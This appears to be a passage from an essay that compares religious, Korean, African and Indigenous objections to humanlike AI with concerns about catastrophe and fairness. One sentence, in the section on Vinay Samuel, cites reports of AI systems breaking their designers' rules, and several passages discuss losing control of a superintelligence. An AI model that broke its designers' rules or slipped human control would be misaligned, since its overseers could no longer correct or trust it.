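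Besides Gabi, other robots recite sermons, answer questions and join in ceremonies at temples from China to South Korea, according to Alvear (2026), in *Robots monjes con inteligencia artificial que ya existen en el mundo*, and Japan has a robot monk called Buddharoid. NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026) summarises the views of the Singapore historian Jack Meng-Tat Chia, who points out that Buddhists have also quietly used AI to translate scriptures and digitise fragile manuscripts. Those uses seem to cause much less trouble, probably because the software isn't made to look like a monk.

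### Jeong and a father who still answers

Many Koreans would judge a humanlike machine by what it does to their attachments. *Jeong* is attachment built up through shared life. According to *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions*, it can bind people to relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and to places or objects. It can be sweet or resentful, and the resentful form keeps people together even when they can't stand each other. People who share jeong think of themselves more as *uri*, "we", than as separate individuals.

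In February 2020 the Korean broadcaster MBC showed *Meeting You*, a documentary in which Jang Ji-sung met a virtual-reality version of her daughter Nayeon, who had died of leukaemia in 2016, aged seven. A team had spent nearly a year making the avatar to give Jang the proper farewell she had never had. According to the article, almost two-thirds of the nation watched the first season, but its evidence is almost 36 million views of a YouTube clip, which would include views from abroad and repeat views. The programme was certainly popular, and MBC made further seasons.

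A chatbot is harder to judge because it has no set ending. Suppose a woman in Busan loses her father, and a company offers to train a chatbot on ten years of his text messages. For a monthly fee, it would write to her in his style at any hour.

Jeong gives her good reasons to try the chatbot. Her attachment to her father did not end when he died, and Korean families already make offerings to their dead on set days each year. It also matters little that the chatbot feels nothing, because people can have jeong for a house or an old coat. If she and her father parted on bad terms, she might use it to say what she hadn't managed to, much as Jang did. She could also keep it as she keeps his letters.

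She also has reasons, based on jeong, to refuse some versions of the product. Her bond with her father came from thirty years of meals and quarrels that the chatbot had no part in, so it can remind her of him but can't take over his side of the bond. A company that invites her to carry on "talking to Dad" is therefore misdescribing what it sells. A version that is always patient would also leave out the resentful half of the attachment. If her father was stubborn and never apologised, a chatbot that apologises every night doesn't behave like him. And since he belonged to a "we", she should not commission the chatbot if her mother and brothers object, or talk to it instead of to them.

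The case becomes more difficult if she writes to the chatbot every evening for five years. She will have shared a good deal of life with it and, by the ordinary meaning of the word, will have jeong for the chatbot itself. Nothing in the concept makes that wrong. But she may no longer be able to tell her two attachments apart, and a company could end one of them by closing her account. This is a strong reason for a design like MBC's, whose ending everybody knows about in advance.

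Jeong could be taken to favour never saying goodbye, since its main feature is that it lasts. The article connects closure with sweet jeong and its absence with resentful jeong, but a Korean widow might find the idea of closure rather foreign. Jeong is not a code, and nobody has the authority to rule on what it forbids. But it does draw attention to the history of a bond and the other people in it, which asking whether the chatbot is conscious would miss.

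The Christian ethicist Yongsup Song wants to build jeong into machines. He proposes "AI with jeong", which grows attached to its users over time, and "AI with abundant jeong", which is compassionate from the start. He prefers jeong to *agape*, the Christian ideal of self-sacrificing love, because agape can demand sacrifice from only one side, whereas people in jeong keep their own agency even when the relationship is unequal. His first proposal respects the idea that jeong takes time, but it assumes that a machine can become attached to someone. The second is harder to make sense of, because Koreans don't ordinarily use "jeong" for an attachment installed in a factory before the two parties have met. It might be kindness, or a good imitation of it, and the woman in Busan would find an imitation that seemed fond of her from the start the hardest kind to give up.

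## African, Indigenous and Asian Christian views

Ubuntu, a southern African ethic, makes people depend on one another more than the Korean idea of *jeong* does. A Korean woman who has lost touch with everyone she loved is lonely, but she is still seen as a person. Many philosophers of ubuntu hold that people become persons only through their relations with others, and that they can lose that status by treating others badly enough.

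### Personhood as an achievement

The usual summary of ubuntu is a proverb in Zulu and related languages, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Here "person" is a moral title as well as a biological term. Writing about African thought more widely, the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that a newborn is not yet a person in this sense and becomes one by growing into the duties of a community. *From Rationality to Relationality* (Wright 2020) explains that people may call someone who harms the community *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person". The wrongdoer is still human and can regain the title.

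When South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty in 1995, several judges appealed to ubuntu, and the people they protected were convicted murderers. Being declared a non-person therefore doesn't have to mean losing one's dignity, so the power to make that declaration may be less dangerous than it sounds. Similarly, people might owe a machine some respect even if it has not earned the status of a person.

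### Mhlambi's argument

Wright's article summarises *From Rationality to Relationality*, a paper by Sabelo Mhlambi, who founded the technology company Bantucracy. BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* describes the company as focused on ubuntu ethics. Mhlambi argues that Western thinkers made rationality the mark of a person, and that Europeans then used this standard to deny full status to women and colonised peoples. AI developers inherited the standard when they set out to build machines that reason. In ubuntu, relationships make someone a person, so a machine gets no closer to being one by reasoning well.

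Mhlambi uses the same premise against AI that weakens communities. In Wright's summary, ubuntu has three pillars: social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Predictive policing damages these by reducing a person to data points and treating them as separate from the people around them. This weakens both the person and the community that has lost them. Mhlambi's remedy would require builders to seek fairness and consensus among everyone affected. That would be slow, but he told an interviewer that the slowness was "fine" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

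The history is broadly accurate, but it doesn't show that rationality is the wrong test. Colonial officials who ranked Africans below Europeans applied the test dishonestly, as a Kantian could point out. A theory of personhood also doesn't explain biased software very well, since engineers devoted to ubuntu would still build a biased system if they trained it on the records of a biased police force.

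Mhlambi's premise is more useful on the question of consent. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the dominant model of privacy as individual control over access to one's own data and consent to its use. Relational critics reply that data about one person affects others. If a grandmother lets a household robot record her, it also records her neighbours' gossip and talk of her grandson's debts. Mhlambi developed this argument with the philosopher Simona Tiribelli. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Tiribelli (2023) argues that the usual principle of autonomy misses many such harms, and proposes a relational version that draws partly on ubuntu.

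### A robot in the household

If relationships make someone a person, a robot with enough of them might qualify. Suppose a family in Soweto has kept a talking robot for ten years. It reminds the grandmother to take her pills and tells the children stories, and the neighbours greet it by name. It has arguably done more for the household than one of the human relatives has.

Mhlambi's framework doesn't clearly exclude this robot. Wright reports that under ubuntu, a machine's personhood would be judged by its service to the community, and that a machine would lose the status by spying on people. Jecker and colleagues (2022) go further and give moral standing to Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* who is a sick girl's devoted companion, because of its relationships and helpfulness. They deny personhood to Adam, a robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* that has impressive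 abilities but lacks close social ties. Many Western philosophers would count Adam as a person. Wareham similarly argues that an African account of personhood that looks hostile to AI persons could admit them.

Klara's case also exposes a weakness in the view that standing depends on present ties. By the end of Ishiguro's novel, the girl has grown up and Klara, the robot, sits discarded in a yard, so it would have lost most of its standing. By the same rule, a refugee who arrives in Soweto knowing nobody would have a weaker claim to personhood than a local family's robot. No defender of ubuntu would want that result, so present ties can't be the whole test.

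Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, rejects machine personhood altogether. He argues that ubuntu involves mutual recognition, shared vulnerability and accountability to one another, and that chatbots simulate social life without sharing in it. The Soweto robot fits this description because it doesn't go hungry when the grandmother's pension is late and can't be shamed for repeating her secrets to the manufacturer. Naidoo accepts that designers can build systems that support communities, but he thinks anyone who says an AI can itself practise ubuntu misunderstands what persons are.

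A baby isn't accountable to anyone either, so making accountability the only test of personhood would exclude too many people. Menkiti answers that babies will grow into their duties, but some people with severe mental disabilities never will.

### Metz on the capacity for communal relationship

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, has a more precise theory that deals with such cases. Metz (2011), in *An African Theory of Moral Status*, tries to explain why a severely incapacitated human being matters more than an animal with the same mental abilities. He argues that a being's moral status depends on how capable it is of communal relationship with ordinary human beings, meaning sharing a way of life and caring about one another's good. Samuel and Fayemi (2020), in *A Critique of Thaddeus Metz’s Modal Relational Account of Moral Status*, point out that a being can have this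 capacity as a subject or as an object. The grandmother is a subject when she looks after her neighbours. The woman with a severe disability may be mainly an object of other people's care, but they can include her in their lives much more fully than they could an animal.

Metz bases status on the capacity for communal relationship, so a refugee has full status on the day she arrives. A robot gains no status from ten years of service, because service does not give it any capacity for communal relationship that it lacked when it was new.

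Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, reports that Metz limits moral status to sentient beings, which would exclude the robot if it feels nothing. The obvious reason for the limit is that it is hard to care about the good of something that can't fare well or badly. Coates thinks the limit is a mistake and that Metz's own theory extends beyond sentient beings, which matters for environmental ethics. Even so, a defender of the robot would probably have to show that it has a good of its own, as a tree arguably does. Charging its battery keeps it useful to the family, but it isn't clear that this benefits the robot.

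Molefe (2017), in *A critique of Thad Metz’s African theory of moral status*, gives four reasons to doubt Metz's theory. *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz’s Relational Moral Theory* describes a dispute over whether the theory is really African, since it leaves out religion and metaphysics although African moral life is closely connected with beliefs about the afterlife and supernatural powers. This omission matters for machines because many African communities count dead ancestors as members, so they already accept members without living bodies, though the ancestors earned their place by first living as humans.

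Metz discusses a religious basis for dignity in a chapter of *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (Okyere-Manu, 2021). Some sub-Saharan thinkers base dignity on relationships, and others on vital force, an imperceptible energy from God that runs through everything in varying amounts. On the second view, a robot would have some vital force, but human persons have the most of any perceptible being. Metz treats machines as their designers' tools and considers how to program them. He argues against programming them simply to produce the most well-being for everyone, partly because that would violate the principle that family comes first. For example, a robot programmed that way might leave a family's grandmother lying on the floor to help two strangers.

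### Crowding people out

A robot may keep people apart whether or not it is a person. Friedman (2023) argues that humanoid robots could "crowd out" human relations. This could happen to individuals who spend so much time with a robot that they see much less of other people, even if robots are not widespread. According to ubuntu, people become more fully human through humane relations with one another, so someone with fewer such relations loses part of their humanity. A Confucian would object that an absent grandson has neglected his duty to his grandmother, whereas Friedman's argument applies to the loss of anyone's company, including that of a neighbour who owes her nothing.

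Naidoo adds that talking to chatbots may accustom people to one-sided relationships. The grandson can interrupt the robot, insult it and walk off, and it will be just as friendly the next morning. The worry is reasonable, but Naidoo argues philosophically and doesn't measure whether people carry the habit over to their families. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, traces the danger to companies' reasons for adopting AI, which he thinks may directly oppose communal values.

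The crowding-out argument gives little reason to object to a robot that visits someone nobody else visits. *Robots and dignity from an Afro-communitarian perspective* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of Pretoria, finds clear cases in which AI would undermine dignity and others in which it would enhance it. That seems right, so ubuntu gives no general reason to reject humanlike machines.

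### Making kin with machines

Indigenous artists and scholars in North America and Hawaii also start from relationships, but they are far more willing to include machines. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite ask how Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota people might bring AI into their circles of kinship. They object to treating humans as the centre of creation and to a future in which people treat intelligent machines as slaves.

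The Hawaiian part of the essay puns on *ʻāina*, the land, to suggest that people should treat AI as they treat whatever nourishes them. Pechawis draws on the Plains Cree language, whose speakers class things as animate or inanimate. A toy can become animate while a child plays with it, and a record player is animate although a record is not. Neither class is better, and both have a place in the circle of kinship. On this view, the family can have obligations to the Soweto robot even if it hasn't passed a test of consciousness.

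In Kite's Lakota contribution, stones can have an inner life and speak to people who know how to listen. Computers contain metals and minerals from the earth, so forming a relationship with an AI also means forming one with the mines. A family that treats its robot as kin therefore has to do much more than be polite to it. They also have to care where its cobalt came from, because the robot's materials are kin too. Taking this argument seriously could lead someone to build far fewer machines, or none.

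The essay also reports that when Pechawis raised the idea at a dinner with friends from several Native nations, most opposed it, some vehemently.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Lewis edited after two workshops in Honolulu, turns some of these ideas into guidelines. Under these guidelines, designers should judge the ethics of a whole system, from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth. The paper includes AI systems in the circle of relationships, but leaves each community to decide their status by its own protocols for receiving new beings. The guests at Pechawis's dinner could therefore refuse without contradicting the paper. A community could also reject a company's advertisement for a chatbot that is "part of the family", because a company can't make its product a member of someone else's family.

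Some Indigenous objections concern the use of recorded voices to train machines. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, holds decades of recordings of native speakers. It built its own speech recognition tools and declined to give the recordings to large technology companies. Under its licence, it acts as a guardian of the recordings, and any benefit should go to the people they came from. By that principle, a company that wanted to generate new speech in a dead elder's voice would presumably need the agreement of the elder's community. Tiribelli (2026) argues more generally in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* that programmes promising AI "for good" rest mainly on Western ideas of personhood and so overlook harms to Indigenous peoples and identities.

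### Why the verdicts differ

"Relational" covers two separate claims in these arguments. Naidoo describes what makes someone a person, and he requires each side to recognise and answer to the other. Lewis and his co-authors describe what people owe to the things around them, and a stone can be owed respect without having to answer for anything. Separating the two claims removes much of the disagreement, because a follower of ubuntu could respect the metal in the Soweto robot and still refuse to call the robot a person.

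They still disagree about who can belong. For Naidoo, persons share a human history that no machine can join, while *Making Kin* does not rule machines out. Mhlambi concludes from colonial history that rationality has been a bad measure of persons, while Lewis and his co-authors conclude from it that people should hesitate before treating anything as a mere tool. These conclusions are compatible, but Mhlambi's gives less weight to a machine's intelligence, while the other gives people a reason not to dismiss the machine.

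### Vinay Samuel on playing God

The Christian belief that humans are made in God's image is also relational, but the relation is with God, so a community can't extend that image to a robot by adopting the robot. Canon Vinay Samuel, an Indian theologian who helped found the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, presented a paper on AI at an Evangelical Fellowship of India webinar on 16 October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*, he said that AI cannot become conscious as humans are and that it has revived an ancient urge "to play God".

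Samuel said that tool-making has been part of God's design for humanity since creation, and that the danger is technology ruling the people it should serve. His warning therefore differs from the Islamic rule on image-making, because it could apply to a faceless system but not to a harmless doll. He can consistently warn people against playing God while insisting that they can't succeed, since the wrong can lie in the ambition. The picture-maker in the hadith cannot give life either. Samuel's denial that AI can be conscious is easier to challenge, because Turing's question of whether God could give a machine a soul is a fair one for any Christian.

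Samuel also linked reports of AI systems breaking their designers' rules to the biblical story of human disobedience. But Adam and Eve understood the command they broke, and a machine without consciousness presumably can't sin in that way. Vijayesh Lal, the fellowship's general secretary, makes a more defensible argument in Christian Daily International's *As AI emerges we should not be surprised*. He argues that people are making AI in their own image, its faults mostly reflect theirs, and nobody can outsource their accountability before God. Pope Leo XIV has also warned against obscuring human responsibility.

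### The view from Manila

DeLashmutt (2026), in *The AI ethics debate looks different from Manila*, concludes that principled resistance to AI can become a "luxury good" for professors with large libraries and plenty of staff. The article reports on an international conference of Anglican colleges in July. A colleague from Kenya told him that what one person regards as a shortcut may be the only route another person has. Michael DeLashmutt is a seminary dean in New York, so this is an American's account of what colleagues from elsewhere said.

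Before the conference, the organisers surveyed 30 leaders from 12 countries. DeLashmutt writes in his Religion News Service column that North Americans worried more about the environment and the nature of higher education, while respondents from the global South stressed cost, infrastructure and fair access. Twenty-four of the 30 institutions already used AI in teaching. Colleagues from a women's college in Chennai described students using it to make teaching materials available in less well-served languages. The survey is very small, as DeLashmutt admits, and nearly half of the respondents came from India. Respondents also named human dignity first among the values that should guide their colleges, and they saw access as part of that dignity.

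This is a good argument against telling a college in Chennai to switch off its translation software. It doesn't answer most objections to humanlike machines, because a translation tool doesn't need to have a face or claim to be anyone's friend. What people lose by refusing also doesn't show that refusal is wrong. DeLashmutt adds that critics of AI's supply chains often keep their smartphones, which share most of the same burdens. Kite could agree and extend the objection to smartphones.

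Naidoo, considering the same scarcity, fears what he calls "relational apartheid", in which poorer people increasingly deal with machines while others still get human attention. Suppose a rural clinic installs a counselling chatbot because no counsellor will move there. The Kenyan delegate could say that patients who had nobody now have some help. Naidoo could reply that the health department now has an excuse never to hire a counsellor. The chatbot may well help patients at first but, within ten years, become the department's reason for not hiring anyone.

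## How these objections differ from concerns about catastrophe and fairness

Suppose the counselling chatbot in the rural clinic never gives dangerous advice and works as well in Zulu as in English. Naidoo could still complain that richer patients elsewhere see a human counsellor. A health minister could end that inequality by giving everyone the chatbot, but then even fewer patients would get the human attention he thinks people need. His phrase "relational apartheid" therefore combines a complaint about unfairness with a complaint about the loss of human attention.

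Other objections can be tested the same way, by asking what the objector would still object to if engineers had removed the danger and the bias.

### Four points of comparison

| Concern | What the wrong is | Who suffers it | Does better engineering remove it? | Can consent or benefit outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | People lose control of AI or die because of it | Everyone, including future generations | Yes, if developers can solve alignment | Large benefits might justify a small risk, but nobody can consent for all of humanity |
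| Fairness | A system treats some people worse than others without good reason | The people it treats worse | Often, though an accurate system can still serve an unjust purpose | Seldom, because the people who gain are usually not the ones who lose |
| Religion and dignity | Someone makes, claims or neglects something they shouldn't | Often the maker or user, sometimes a relative or community | Sometimes, but improvement can also make it worse | Jurists and philosophers disagree |

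Religious wrongs often have no victim who could complain. In the hadith, God punishes the picture-maker, though Muslims don't think a statue can injure God. The Daoist gardener fears for his own heart. A secular critic might reply that such wrongs are nobody else's business. That seems fair if a man harms only his own soul by screaming at a robot, but not if a son leaves his father to a machine, because the father loses something too.

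Moosa objects to how a robot looks rather than how well it performs. He accepts a robot without visible features, but he would object to one with a face however well it walked, talked or avoided accidents.

Religious objectors can weigh benefits, though outsiders tend to assume they refuse to. Al-Nawawi came close to refusing, but al-Bur'i permits humanoid robots because of the good they do, and AbuTaleb and colleagues balance benefit against harm. Some people who fear catastrophe are less flexible than al-Bur'i or AbuTaleb and colleagues, and want governments to prohibit superintelligence outright.

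Whether an objection depends on a forecast is often a more revealing difference. People who fear extinction have to think it at least somewhat likely, and most of them would turn to other problems if somebody proved that the chance was one in a trillion. Kharif would still forbid robots in human form. The complaint about an unvisited father doesn't depend on a forecast either. Friedman's claim that robots will crowd out human company does, so it needs evidence about what people do with their robots.

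### A cleaner, a companion and a source of rulings

A humanoid cleaning robot that can't hurt anyone and recognises every skin colour equally well would raise almost no concerns about catastrophe. People who care about fairness may ask what happens to the human cleaners who lose their jobs, and a government could compensate them. Kharif would still forbid the robot's human shape, Confucius might worry about children who kick it, and Kite would ask where its metals came from. The jurists' objection sounds the most absolute of these, yet a manufacturer can meet it most easily, by making a machine that doesn't look human. Kite's objection is much harder to satisfy because that machine would still contain metal.

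A chatbot companion has no body, so prohibitions on humanlike bodies don't apply to it. Suppose it also protects its users' privacy, never encourages self-harm and serves everyone equally well. Friedman's worry about crowding out human relationships and Hershock's worry about craving would remain, and both would grow as the chatbot became better company. A developer could answer that emotional dependence is itself a safety problem, and that a well-designed companion would encourage its users to see their friends. That would address much of Friedman's worry, but it wouldn't resolve the objection to a man having the companion ring his mother every Sunday in his place. She may enjoy the calls and have plenty of friends, but her son still isn't showing her reverence. One could define "safety" broadly enough to include a son's duty to his mother, but the word would then no longer name a separate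 concern.

Better engineering would remove several of the harms that AbuTaleb and colleagues list for machines that give religious rulings, such as misapplied precedents. It would not remove the objection that nobody answers to God for the ruling, which would remain until a mufti signed it. A Shia jurist who thinks that a ruling already exists and only has to be found might have no objection left once the errors were fixed.

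Fairness can also count in favour of such a machine. The Bangladeshi man whose caste barred him from touching certain scriptures got access to them through AI, and a convert who lives far from any scholar could get an answer from it. Someone who wants to reserve religious authority for the proper people may therefore oppose a machine that someone who wants equal access would welcome. This suggests that the religious objection is not only a concern about fairness.

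### A superintelligence that behaves itself

A believer might still object to a superintelligence that does what people intend, harms nobody and favours no group. Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* states this kind of objection most directly. It argues that the danger is that AI will erode people's stewardship of the earth, not that it will "overthrow humanity". On this account, human dignity comes from the capacity to choose rightly, and people lose that capacity by handing their choices to machines.

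One of the essay's examples is an AI judge that rules consistently but leaves no room for mercy. This objection conflicts with concerns about fairness, because researchers who look for bias treat unexplained inconsistency as a warning sign, and a merciful judge is sometimes inconsistent. But a judge who shows mercy mainly to defendants who remind him of his own family is showing the bias those researchers look for, so the essay needs an account of mercy that excludes favouritism. Islamic law suggests one, since it lets a murder victim's family pardon the killer. A machine that only established the facts would leave that right with the family.

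The author also argues, less convincingly, that a self-driving car may prevent accidents but takes moral agency from the driver. Few people become better through near misses on the road, and someone who chooses the safer car has already exercised moral agency.

Other objections, including Hershock's about craving, would also still apply if a machine were safe and fair. Çelik's search for a new account of what makes humans distinctive would become urgent. Abdelnour's warning about treating a machine's answers as absolute would also become urgent, because people would have good reason to trust the machine. The objection to making a human figure would apply only if somebody gave the system a human body.

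Developers could answer some of this by training the superintelligence to leave certain decisions to people, much as Jordan's Iftaa' Department thinks a mufti should sometimes decline to rule. That would preserve much of human choice, but people would exercise their stewardship with the machine's permission. Believers who think God appointed them as stewards may find that hard to accept.

### A conscious machine

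If a machine became conscious, several of these objections would weaken. A companion that said it was fond of its user might be telling the truth. Metz's restriction of moral status to sentient beings would no longer exclude the Soweto robot. Advaitins who say that machines can't be conscious would have to admit a mistake or explain how the machine acquired a subtle body. The claim that recognising a machine lowers human beings would also need more support, because refusing to recognise it would start to resemble what Geraci's colonists did when they denied, out of self-interest, that the Khoikhoi had a religion.

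If machines could feel pain, the Buddhist objection to creating a sufferer would become much stronger, and Lewis and his co-authors' complaint about treating machines as slaves would become fairly literal. The Confucian reason not to kick a robot, which concerned the kicker's character, would be almost unnecessary, because the robot's pain would be a stronger reason.

Some of these objections would hardly change if the machines were conscious. Kharif's argument is about their shape. Consciousness alone would not make a machine that acts as a mufti a *mukallaf*, a person accountable under Islamic law, and a son would still have a duty to visit his father.

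Machine consciousness would unsettle the secular concerns just as much. People who work on fairness would have to ask whether a conscious machine deserved equal treatment. People who work on catastrophe would have to ask, as Peters does, whether making it serve human aims was a form of enslavement. A control method might seriously wrong a conscious superintelligence even if it would be excellent engineering for an unconscious one.

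### Where the concerns overlap

Some Muslims object to AI because they expect it to end the human race. In Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, a Moroccan-American emeritus professor draws on the historian David Noble, who traced modern technology to a medieval Christian hope of recovering the powers that Adam lost in Eden. The professor thinks engineers inherited this hope, often unconsciously, and now want to replace Adam's descendants with immortal machines. He quotes Elon Musk's suggestion that humanity could be the "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a larger one. The professor calls this project "a grave form of disbelief". In his account, God made Adam out of clay and told the angels to bow to him, and machines meant to displace Adam are like Satan, who refused.

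He predicts the same outcome as people who fear catastrophe, but he objects to it for a different reason. If every human being freely agreed to become a happy digital mind, he could still say that people had rejected the form of life God gave them. A secular critic might struggle to say what had gone wrong, since nobody would have been killed against their will. His main objection would not apply to a superintelligence that remained a tool and replaced nobody. He exaggerates what engineers want, since he relies on remarks by Musk and a few futurists, and many people who build AI have no wish to replace anyone.

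Religious writers also condemn bias and exploitation. The *Critical Muslim* essay complains that most AI systems in the Arab world and Southeast Asia are imports, built on data with Western biases. Yaqub Chaudhary, in his essay for the Future of Life Institute, compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made their staffs seem alive. He says the modern illusion depends on hiding the machinery behind it, including workers around the world who supply the systems with human input. Fair pay could help those workers, but it would not answer Chaudhary's objection to the illusion itself, because well-paid workers could still sustain it.

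Western religious leaders make dignity arguments as well. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching issued in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no body, experience neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what love, work or responsibility means. He quoted this passage in an address of 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), and said that machines are instruments, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm confronting a faceless entity.

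These are two separate arguments. The passage from the encyclical would not describe a machine that felt joy and pain, but the warning about responsibility would still apply, because a company could use a conscious machine to avoid blame as easily as an unconscious one. AbuTaleb and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion from Islamic law, so the position is hardly distinctively Western or non-Western.

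In the same address, Leo said that a person whose name goes on a list of suspects or into a border-control database risks becoming a mere piece of data. A critic concerned with fairness would ask whether the list contains more mistakes about some groups than others. Leo's complaint would also apply to a list with no mistakes, as would Mhlambi's complaint about predictive policing. But Leo also raised concerns about fairness and catastrophe in the address. He asked for the benefits of AI to reach those most in need, and he preferred a reliable system to an extremely powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately predict or control.

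Leo thinks the decisive question is "What purpose should it serve?" (English version reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). Promta and Himma asked much the same question about AI from a Buddhist standpoint in 2008. Leo is less likely to share the jurists' objection to solid human figures, since Catholic churches contain many such figures.

### Is fear of superintelligence a Western story?

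Ammar Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thinks that the fear of AI as a dangerous new species is largely a Western narrative. He argues that many other traditions have stories in which powerful beings appear, live among people, serve some function and then change or withdraw, without threatening human existence. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025), he uses the claim to support a wider theory, "cultural co-genesis", that moral values arise through exchanges between cultures, not within each one separately.

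Younas's Islamic examples are the Mahdi, a guide whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world, and the Dajjal, a false messiah. He says such figures belong to a moral journey under God's guidance and are not uncontrollable threats. Muslims do expect God to remain in control, but the Dajjal is a poor example of a powerful being whom people meet calmly. The hadiths describe his coming as a terrible trial, and many Muslims ask God in their daily prayers to protect them from it.

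The rest of the survey is poorly supported. Younas says that Confucians care about harmonious relationships more than cosmic disruption, but he cites an article on Buddhist ideas about the end of the world and the paper by Doctor and colleagues on Buddhism and care. He also says that many Indigenous American and African peoples see spiritual forces as part of a web of mutual obligations, but one of his two sources is an article about *dharma* in international relations. His source for the Islamic claim is a book chapter called "Indigenous peoples". He also points out that dinosaurs came and went without a moral apocalypse, but that offers little reassurance about human extinction.

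There are also counterexamples. The emeritus professor in *Assahifa* fears extinction on Qur'anic grounds, and Raghav, the Advaitin, compared AI to nuclear weapons. Yi Zeng, the Beijing scientist whose database Younas uses for his second argument, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The professor's case partly supports Younas, though, since nearly everyone the professor quotes on the coming end of humanity is American or European. He seems to have taken the forecast from Western writers and added his own reasons for being appalled by it.

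The origin of a fear doesn't show whether the fear is justified. Whether developers can control a machine far more capable than themselves depends on the machine and their methods, so the answer doesn't vary by culture. Younas accepts that worries about existential risk have some merit and that nobody should dismiss legitimate risks. His suggestion that people might recognise and perhaps even honour AI as an "other" is attractive, but such a relationship would also depend on how the AI behaves.

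For his second argument, Younas read the keywords of the Linking AI Principles database, which covers more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies worldwide. He found ten shared themes, including fairness, safety, long-term responsibility and human dignity, and takes this as evidence that cultures are already creating ethics together. The overlap might equally show that officials borrow from one another's documents, since he notes that many of them echo or cite each other. People can also disagree about what a shared word means, as they often do with "dignity". And if safety and long-term responsibility appear on lists from every region, the contrast between a fearful West and a calm rest of the world looks weaker.

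The image of AI as a rival species has a particular history, and people with other stories may not find it the natural way to describe the danger. Knowing this is useful to anyone who wants to discuss the danger with them.

### How safety groups have approached believers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks, has held discussions about religion and AI since at least 2024. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* justifies the project on the grounds that about 84 percent of people subscribe to a traditional religion, but religious views are largely missing from strategic discussions about AI. The institute has published essays by Buddhist, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and Catholic thinkers. It co-organised a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja in 2024, and in 2025 it supported a consultation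 of 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi and an event on AI and spirituality in Haridwar, a Hindu holy city.

At the Vatican in October 2024, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between helpful AI tools and the pursuit of a "digital god" that people could lose control of. The phrase combines a worry about idolatry with a worry about losing control. In his essay for the institute, Chaudhary recalls the golden calf, an idol in the Qur'an that the people of Moses made by melting down their valuables and worshipped even though it could only make a lowing sound. People could likewise worship a weak machine, and they could also lose control of a dangerous one that nobody worships. A believer who joins Tegmark's campaign because of idolatry may find that the proposed remedy, keeping AI under human control, does not stop people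 from worshipping it.

The Future of Life Institute has more influence through its money than through its slogans. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, with a deadline in February 2026. Applicants had to name moral "red lines" that AI must not cross. Each group could choose its own, but applicants could easily guess that the institute hoped to read about loss of control. Elsewhere, the call gave its aim as "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable", and one of its two examples was a letter from American evangelical leaders that opposed building smarter-than-human machines nobody knows how to control.

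Still, the call covered much more than extinction, including the dignity of work, religious liberty, the protection of lonely people from manipulative companions, and the right of communities to reject a technology. Sixteen projects won grants, and none of their published summaries mentions extinction or superintelligence. Several projects concern human dignity or the family, and Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, will teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so they show what the groups chose to emphasise but not what they will teach.

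The choice of winners may matter more than the instructions. Eleven of the sixteen grants went to Christian projects, counting one hosted by Latter-day Saints. Two went to Muslim projects and one each to a Hindu, a Jewish and a joint Christian and Muslim project. None went to Buddhist, Sikh, Confucian or Indigenous projects. Perhaps few such groups applied, especially since proposals had to be in English. The grants mostly support traditions that believe in a single creator, and followers of those traditions can readily object to a "digital god".

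The institute also paid for *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, two free five-unit courses, one for Christian groups and one for Muslim groups, from AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Each course combines technical basics with religious teaching. In the last unit, participants decide how to apply what they have learned, and the organisers expect members of the same group to decide differently. They say they want believers to take part more effectively in policy discussions about AI's risks and opportunities. *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes pilots in churches and mosques on the American west coast, so the Muslim course began with the concerns of Muslims in places such as Oakland, not Cairo or Jakarta.

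Critics could suspect these efforts of recruiting believers for a cause that isn't theirs. A January job notice from IslamiCity (2026), a Muslim website, shows how that might happen, though it names no funder. It sought an instructor to translate "complex technical and philosophical AI risks" into Islamic ethical frameworks. Someone who starts from a list of risks and looks for Islamic terms for them will probably miss Kharif's objection to a robot's face, because the list doesn't include it.

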